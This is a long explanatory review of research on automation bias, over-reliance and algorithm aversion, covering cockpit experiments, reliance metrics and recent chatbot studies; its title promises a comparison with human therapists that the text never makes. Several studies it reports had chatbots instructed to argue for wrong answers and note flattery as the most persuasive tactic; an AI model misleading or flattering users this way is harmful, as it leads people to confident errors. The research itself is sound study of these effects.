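# Automation bias and trust in AI advice, with AI therapy chatbots compared with human therapists

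## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Psychologists first described it in pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts a flight simulation in which experimenters made the cockpit's alert display show a false engine fire warning. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a real fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

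A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine, such as shutting down a healthy engine on a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot on autopilot hears no alarm and fails to notice that the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study of pilots flying computerised cockpits, attributes both errors to the habit of using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. The idea has carried over to AI with little change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

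Complacency, a related term, means monitoring automation too little to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency and automation bias overlap most in omission errors, since a person who is not monitoring will miss whatever the aid fails to detect. Researchers disagree about whether to separate the two, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful for measurement because an experimenter can record how often someone checks the gauges even when nothing goes wrong, but can observe automation bias only when the aid is wrong.

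### The cockpit and simulator experiments

In an early experiment in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were prone to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared, so people's own accounts of why they followed a machine are poor evidence.

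People might simply miss things, with or without a computer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the full design. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flight task in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response.

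Eight runs, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 events in total. The aid was right on 88 of them. On six it gave no prompt when the map or gauges showed that a response was needed, and on the other six it recommended an action that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that every other instrument was always accurate, so anyone who checked those instruments could know the right response.

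| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row made the experiment well known, because both groups faced identical events and only the aid differed. The last row, which matters as much, shows that people with the aid did better overall, by about five events in 100. They gained eleven on the ordinary events but lost two to extra misses and four to false prompts. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm a missed event or a wrong action causes, and a count of correct responses gives every event equal weight.

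Only one aided participant resisted all six false prompts, and 23% followed every one. Yet participants estimated, on average, that the aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, below the actual figure of 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), but they were asked after the task and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

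The participants were students earning course credit on an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not apply to airline crews. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka had some work alone and others in pairs. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Romeo and Conti use the standard definition of trust, which John Lee and Katrina See gave in 2004, as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's advice or leaving a task to it. The two often go together, but people sometimes rely on a system they don't fully trust. The students in Skitka's study rated the aid below its true reliability and still followed most of its false prompts. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and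 lawyers, many of whom did not regard risk-assessment software as particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

A trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did. Measures of skill with AI have the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. The others measured what people believed about themselves.

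Appropriate reliance on AI advice means accepting each piece of advice that is right and rejecting each piece that is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that does as well or better. Researchers also speak of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. This is a coarser standard, because someone who correctly expects an AI to be right 80% of the time may still accept every one of its mistakes.

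### Two error rates

The first standard measure consists of two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice the person rejects.

Suppose that an AI gives advice on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Under-reliance, the share of right answers rejected, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The user accepts 76 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, and so gets 82 cases right. That is two more than the AI alone, and a manager who saw only this total might conclude that human oversight was working. Another user could reach the same total with different rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

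| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 17.5% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 20% |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 82% |

Accuracy hides this difference when the AI is usually right. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate, then final accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). With a good AI, 1 − *p* is small, so even a very high over-reliance rate lowers accuracy only a little. Over-reliance lowers accuracy more when the AI is wrong more often. If the same two people kept the same rates on a new kind of case where the AI was right only half the time, the first person's accuracy would fall to 62.5%, while the second's would stay at about 81%.

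The difference can be quantified with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception that Peh and colleagues propose for tasks where people check an AI's work. It measures a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to accept answers. Under its usual assumptions, that ability is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, after each rate is converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 1.1 for the first user and 1.8 for the second, where zero would mean no ability. The first user compensates by accepting nearly everything, which works as long as the AI is right four times in five.

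Most experiments nonetheless report accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but accepting bad advice raises that figure as much as accepting good advice.

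The two error rates don't show whether the advice caused an error, since a person who accepts a wrong answer may have been going to give it anyway. For this reason, most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect an answer before they show the advice. Suppose the first user, working alone, was right in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, then kept six of those answers and gave up six after seeing the advice. In the other eight cases, the user had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice caused only six of the 14 errors. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that leave out the cases where the first answer already agrees with the advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice, which is six out of 12 in this example. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers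 that people correct after right advice.

Medical researchers often divide the number of overturned answers by all cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. They report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 overturned answers out of 560). Earlier medical studies that used this method found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with Skitka's 65% because the denominators differ. The first user in the example would score 6% among all cases, 50% among right first answers followed by wrong advice, and 70% among all cases with wrong advice. The two-week break adds uncertainty, because an expert who judges the same image twice will not always give the same figure, even without AI.

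All of these measures need a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has none, and that hardly any measures exist yet for such cases.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, accepting and rejecting are too crude, because people usually move part of the way. The second standard measure, which Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced in 1997, records how far:

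weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it in full. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above one means they moved past it.

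Rosbach and colleagues cite the argument that a weight of about 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People move only about 30% of the way on average. General practitioners who received an AI's estimate of cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In a statistical model of the final estimates from the pathology experiment, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

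A high weight alone doesn't show automation bias, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the correct answer in the example was 60, the user's error fell from 20 points to 5. If it was 40, the user's first answer was exactly right and the final one was 15 points off. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so a study has to report it separately for good and bad advice to show whether users relied on the advice appropriately.

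The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. For example, a first answer of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43 give a weight of 3. Many researchers cap such values at zero or one, which can hide how strongly some people reacted. Another version divides the distance between the first and final answers by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final answer and the advice. The result is always between zero and one, but an answer that stops short of the advice can get the same score as one that overshoots it. With a first answer of 40 and advice of 60, final answers of 55 and 70 both score 0.75.

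### What exactly the fault is

These figures do not show why people followed a machine that was wrong, and researchers disagree about what the fault is. Mosier and Skitka describe it as a failure to check, in which people save mental effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey describe it as trusting the system more than its performance warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that these accounts describe different cases. They use "weak automation bias" for following the machine without consulting available evidence against it, and "strong automation bias" for following it even after attending to that evidence.

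In their view, both kinds require contrary evidence that someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when no instrument shows a conflict has made an error but has not shown automation bias. If the workload made checking impossible, the error is not automation bias either, and more of the blame shifts to whoever set the workload.

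Weak bias is easy to document. In an experiment with 120 final-year medical students on a simulated prescribing system, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as negligence, at least where lives are at stake.

Whether strong bias exists as a separate phenomenon is less certain. A sceptic can argue that people behave rationally when they see contrary evidence, doubt their own reading of it and defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on the user's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the scoring system was built on data with few similar applicants, but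 defers to it because it is usually right. The gap in the data gave the officer a specific reason to trust the system less in this case.

The example is convincing, but the reply proves less about the pathology study, which it presents as a close match for strong bias. Deferring to a source that is better on average will sometimes overturn a right answer, so 38 such cases do not by themselves show misplaced trust. It is more telling that only 29 switches to the AI's answer corrected a wrong estimate. A trust game by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues gives stronger support because it shows players setting aside a judgement they had already reached. Among players who had judged for themselves that a partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when AI advice encouraged it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

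Failed checking and misplaced trust can also occur together. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes to AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider the loss of responsibility the most serious fault of strong bias. Institutions keep a person in charge of decisions about life and liberty so that someone weighs the reasons in the particular case and can answer for the result. A person who says "there was evidence that the output was wrong, but the system has generally been reliable" is citing the system's record, when the affected person was owed reasons about the case. They call the person's error morally worse than the same error by a machine openly given authority to decide, because the person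 was there to prevent it.

They also concede that deference can be rational where a system clearly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify, and that human intervention there might be undesirable. As systems improve, this will be true of more decisions, and for some of them, insisting on independent judgement will mean accepting more errors to have someone who can answer for them. Whether to accept that is a choice about values. An over-reliance rate cannot inform it, because the rate does not distinguish a doctor who weighs wrong advice, accepts it and can say why from one who accepts it without examining it.

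## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

People may accept a wrong answer without checking it because they are busy with something else, assume the machine knows better, find the answer well written, or see no reason to keep looking once they have an answer. Experiments give some support to each explanation, but most don't separate the causes. The evidence that people accept wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one reason.

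### Limited attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to limits on attention. A busy operator has little reason to divert attention to checking an aid that is nearly always right, and so may skip the other instruments or look at them without taking in what they show. This can happen even to someone who knows the aid can fail.

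The account fits Skitka's students, who had several tasks to do at once, but it fits less well when someone asks a chatbot a question and has nothing to do but read the reply. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied that situation in three experiments with 1,372 people.

The researchers used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

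In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those with access to it solved 71.0% of those for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. They opened it for only a little over half of the puzzles, so these averages include many they worked on without it. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

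The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and then read an argument for ten cents counts as having followed the advice. A better measure is the loss of accuracy, which averaged 14 percentage points across all the puzzles with wrong advice. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the loss was about 27 points when they opened it.

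Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They see automation bias as a matter of specific errors, whereas in cognitive surrender the person stops deliberating altogether. But the experiments recorded people's answers, which cannot show whether someone stopped thinking or thought and was persuaded. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the research to managers, reports the broader argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments cannot establish that, because they only tested people on seven puzzles with a chatbot available.

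Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, counts against a shortage of attention as the main reason people follow a chatbot's wrong answers, because people in a hurry didn't follow them more often. Some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit clearly impaired people's own reasoning, cutting the share of correct answers on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Yet people in a hurry consulted the chatbot about as often as the others (for 50% of puzzles, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%). The test is imperfect, because the time limit also left less time to type a question and read the reply.

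### The belief that machines know better

People who trust AI more also follow more of its errors. In the first of these experiments, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation on a trust questionnaire. Participants completed the questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just relied on it. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests that some people followed them because they could not see the mistake.

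A more direct test gives people the same kind of advice and changes only what they believe about its source. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) did this with a trust game played for real money. The advice swayed players when it was attributed to an AI but not when it was attributed to a human expert. They concluded that merely knowing an AI had produced the advice led people to over-rely on it, even when it contradicted the information they had.

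This frequently cost the players money and had undesired effects on third parties. The effects on third parties matter separately because, unlike the players, they had not chosen to rely on a machine's judgement. The experiment is earlier evidence from a single economic game, so its numbers may not hold for today's chatbots. But it usefully separates the effect of people's beliefs about the source from the persuasiveness of a long reply.

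Over-reliance does not require a high opinion of the machine, though, as Skitka's experiment showed.

Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that experience of a machine's errors corrects misplaced trust only when people find out about the errors. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

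When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to agree with a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no persuasive advantage in being consistently right.

Feedback did not stop everyone from accepting wrong answers. In the first experiment, some of the 123 students discussed four questions with a chatbot that was wrong every time, and saw the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, 61% of them still adopted its answer. The researchers had chosen the question on which each student felt least sure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the chatbot accounts for perhaps 20 percentage points. Still, with only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always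 right, because students can choose the other answer, but most of them did not.

Students who had the consistently wrong chatbot noticed its errors. When asked afterwards how often it said incorrect things, they gave it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the consistently right chatbot. But they were much less able to tell why it was wrong. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

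Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such prompt corrections. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. A user can therefore keep overestimating a chatbot through a long series of errors.

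### Fluent wording and confidence

People who know a subject can usually explain it more easily than people who do not, so a person's fluency is some evidence of their knowledge. A chatbot can write equally complete and confident sentences whether its answer is true or false. Readers who treat good wording as a sign of accuracy will therefore accept some errors that they might have questioned if the wording were clumsier.

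The best evidence that wording matters comes from the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which compared a full conversation with a single line giving the AI assistant's answer, such as "The correct answer is: A". The conversation persuaded people substantially more often. Because the advice came from an AI assistant in both cases, something in the text had an effect beyond any general belief about machines.

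In the fourth experiment, participants accepted advice from chatbots 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the gap may reflect how well the chatbots and humans argued as much as what people believed about AI.

People did not generally adopt true claims more often than false ones, as they should have if they had been weighing the arguments. In the first experiment, students adopted the chatbot's answer to the final question 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all four experiments, true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers, and never when they saw just the single line.

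The conversations nevertheless made students much more confident. On the final question, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so students could have become more accurate only by telling sound arguments from unsound ones, which they failed to do.

Shaw and Nave found a similar but smaller effect. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as sure when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

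Accepting an answer makes people more confident, which in turn makes them less likely to check it, since people look for errors when they feel uncertain. These experiments do not show how much of that confidence comes from fluency. In a conversation, the chatbot also gives reasons, answers objections and compliments the user, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Fluency is a plausible cause, but neither team isolated its effect, which would require presenting the same reasons in both polished and halting prose.

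### A ready answer

The simplest explanation is that once an answer is on the screen, the question looks settled and people stop searching. This can happen even if they don't trust the AI and the answer isn't well written. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this explanation in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by letting people decline to answer, an option that most studies of AI advice leave out.

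Their five experiments, with 3,132 people recruited online, used the same six questions about visual details in films. One was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, expecting a language model trained mainly on text to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, got almost all of the questions wrong.

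The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer with or without access to the AI. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave a question blank, and the researchers counted both, along with random typing, as declining to answer. In Study 1a, participants queried the model live, and about one request in ten failed. To avoid this in the later studies, the researchers recorded three answers from the model to each question and showed participants one at random.

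In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They saw this explained once at the start of Study 2, and at every question in Studies 3 and 4. Participants had to request the advice in every study except Study 4, which displayed it automatically.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
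|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice displayed) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice displayed) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly across Studies 2 to 4, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

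In Study 4, the share of people who declined to answer fell just as far when the AI's advice appeared without a request as when people asked for it. This counts against the possibility that the advice has no effect because people who ask for it may already have decided to answer. Search engines and writing assistants increasingly show AI answers unrequested, before users have formed a view of their own.

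Every response was right, wrong or a refusal, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the table. In Study 4 without payment, it was about 38% without AI and 92% with it. Refusals fell by 33 points and right answers by 20, which together account for the 53-point increase. Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the totals that the advice must have replaced some answers that people knew or could have reached by themselves, because people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right.

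Unpaid participants with AI were right 7% to 11% of the time, which is hardly better than if they had copied every recorded answer. The researchers' scoring key counts some of those answers as correct. It accepts "green" for the colour of a turtle, which is what one recorded answer said. It also accepts "white" for a team's shirts, which another recorded answer described as white with blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would have been right about 6% of the time, or 11% if the coders also accepted the answer about the shirts. These scoring flaws make little difference to the main finding, since they do not affect how many people declined.

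Payment had no significant effect on how often people declined in Study 2, but in Studies 3 and 4 it raised refusals among people with AI by about six points. The researchers had expected payment to increase refusals and access to AI to weaken that effect, but AI did not significantly weaken it in any of the studies. Payment also made people request less advice, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3. People with AI gave more right answers when paid, though still far fewer than people without AI.

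At the rates in Study 4, an average paid participant would still lose about four cents over the six questions without AI and 39 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing to use their own judgement without reducing their ability to do so. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports this. With payment and immediate feedback, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. That would be hard to explain if they had been unable to find the errors. It suggests that people accept wrong answers partly because they are reluctant to make an effort, including the effort of correcting an answer they have been given.

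It is less clear why a ready answer has this effect. Marcoccia and colleagues favour an explanation they call "epistemia", in which people accept AI output without checking it because it sounds plausible and coherent. They acknowledge that people may instead trust the AI, or may feel that having a suggestion makes it easier to commit to an answer, and that their data cannot separate these explanations. The experiments also had no group that received suggestions from another person or a search engine, so a ready answer from any source might have had the same effect.

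Whether delegating to an AI is sensible depends on what people could have known at the time. The researchers argue that deferring to the AI could not have been sensible because its advice was usually wrong, but it may have been, since participants had little way of discovering that the questions had been picked to defeat the model. For example, someone who doesn't know what pet Asenath keeps may reasonably suppose that an AI would know.

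The fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence of automation bias in the sense that Jovchevski and colleagues defend, which requires contrary evidence that the person could have recognised. The lost right answers are better evidence, since people who remembered the film, or could have with a little effort, had such contrary evidence. The rise in confidence is also hard to justify, because a person may reasonably give an unverified answer as a best guess without having grounds to be 76% sure of it.

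### How often wrong answers do harm

Researchers studying how people respond to AI errors have to supply the errors. Shaw and Nave supplied wrong answers on about half of the puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues did so on nearly every question. The results show what people do when an AI is wrong. The harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

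Shaw and Nave's figures show how much this matters. Let *b* be people's accuracy without AI, *r* their accuracy when the AI is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Access to the AI raises average accuracy whenever the share of questions on which it is right exceeds

(*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

With 45.8% for *b*, 71.0% for *r* and 31.5% for *w*, the threshold is about 36%. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, average accuracy is 69%. If it is right half the time, as in this experiment, average accuracy is 51%, still better than the 46% of people working alone. So people gained a little on average, even though the experiment was designed to reveal cognitive surrender.

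This calculation assumes that people would treat the advice the same way at every level of reliability. The threshold is low because people do badly on these puzzles without help. It would be higher for someone working on a subject they know well, because wrong advice could change more of their right answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues cannot make a similar comparison, because their experiments had no condition in which the advice was mostly right. They say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. If they do, the change would often be an improvement, since a right answer is normally more useful than "I don't know".

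The error rate of AI advice in ordinary use is unknown. The film questions are a small example of how quickly it can change. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to newer models, and by their scoring key GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five. The researchers judged that every model failed the question about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. One answer to each of six questions is far too little to estimate a general error rate, but it shows that a result from one model can be a poor guide to the advice people now receive.

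A single figure would have limited use in any case, because errors are unevenly spread. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled with simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. Models have improved since then, but as long as some unevenness remains, a user who sees an AI solve a hard problem cannot safely conclude that it will get an easier one right.

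Scores on standard tests do not measure how often chatbots answer people's real questions wrongly, because the tests contain a different mix of questions. Estimating that rate directly would require a sample of real questions with known answers. The answers to many real questions are unknown or become clear only much later, which also keeps users from learning when to be careful.

As models improve, people may also become more likely to accept the errors that remain. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 96% of students whose chatbot had been right in all four earlier discussions adopted a false answer when it argued for one, compared with 71% of those whose chatbot had been right half the time. The groups had only 24 and 21 students, but a difference in this direction is to be expected, because a good record is a reason to trust an adviser.

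If an AI became much more reliable, users would accept far fewer wrong answers in total, even if they trusted it more. The share of wrong answers they accept can rise from 71% to 100% at most, an increase of about two-fifths, while an AI that goes from one error in ten answers to one in a hundred makes 90% fewer errors. But users of the better AI would be less likely to catch any particular error. That trade-off is good for film trivia but more doubtful where a single mistake can cause serious harm.

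## When people give AI advice too little weight

People also make mistakes by rejecting correct machine advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output in favour of their own wrong judgement. The paper adds that discussion of military AI still focuses on automation bias, partly because today's systems tend to fail by giving plausible but false answers.

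### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people could earn money by betting on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though it made smaller errors than the human. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, such aversion is especially common after people see an algorithm make even one mistake.

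In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite result, which they called "algorithm appreciation". They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for work, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

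The two results are compatible because Logg's participants never saw how good the advice was, while the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared mainly among people who had seen the model's errors.

Seeing a good model's record can reduce people's trust in it because a sound forecast or investment can turn out badly by chance. Jones and colleagues found that feedback helped people tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one, but their questions had definite answers, so a wrong answer was clear evidence against the chatbot. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments, with 1,176 participants and money at stake, in which people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Seeing interim investment results weakened this effect, which the paper attributes to the results distracting people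 from the quality of the recommendations.

People's reactions to AI also depend on the task. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, people respond most negatively in high-stakes areas such as transport, law and social welfare, and least negatively in business operations. People can also prefer a human for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting empathy, though reasons of this kind sometimes lead them to prefer AI. MIT Sloan, the management school, describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI and would pay more for the human. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing.

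### Choosing an adviser and using the advice

Someone who would rather consult a human may still be influenced by an AI's advice after reading it. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, describes a study in which 72% of people who had not seen the responses said they would not prefer an AI's. This fell to 53% among people who saw the responses with their sources labelled, and 46% among those who saw them without labels. Seeing the responses therefore accounted for 19 points of the difference, and hiding who wrote them for seven. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, most participants who could choose their adviser picked the financial professional, although people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more.

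Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested the distinction in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) describes the design in the Russian news article *Ненавидите нейросети?*. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied some investments, made a provisional decision and received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser. They could change the amount they invested, and they won or lost real money.

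The AI's advice influenced people about as much as the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little effect on how they judge a particular piece of advice. If so, general scepticism about AI does little to protect people from its bad recommendations.

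*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster on two such experiments with 138 and 578 people, reports that the preference was mild. It averaged 56.78 in the first experiment, on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. People with a strong preference gave more weight to advice from their preferred kind of adviser, so the equal averages do not mean that preferences never matter. People's stated intention to take advice was a better predictor of their behavior than their preference was.

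Random assignment makes the comparison between advisers fair, but it also removes one way aversion to AI could do harm. Outside a laboratory, people who dislike AI may never ask it anything, even if they would have found its answers persuasive.

Other research has found that people discount AI's advice. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans saw predictions for the S&P 500, a US share index, from human analysts, AI systems or both together, and trusted the human analysts more. This may be because readers have little besides the source by which to judge a stock market forecast, whereas an investment recommendation can be convincing in its own right. People may also judge health advice by its content. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people found advice from nurses more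 credible than advice from AI, but that the nature of the advice often mattered more than who gave it.

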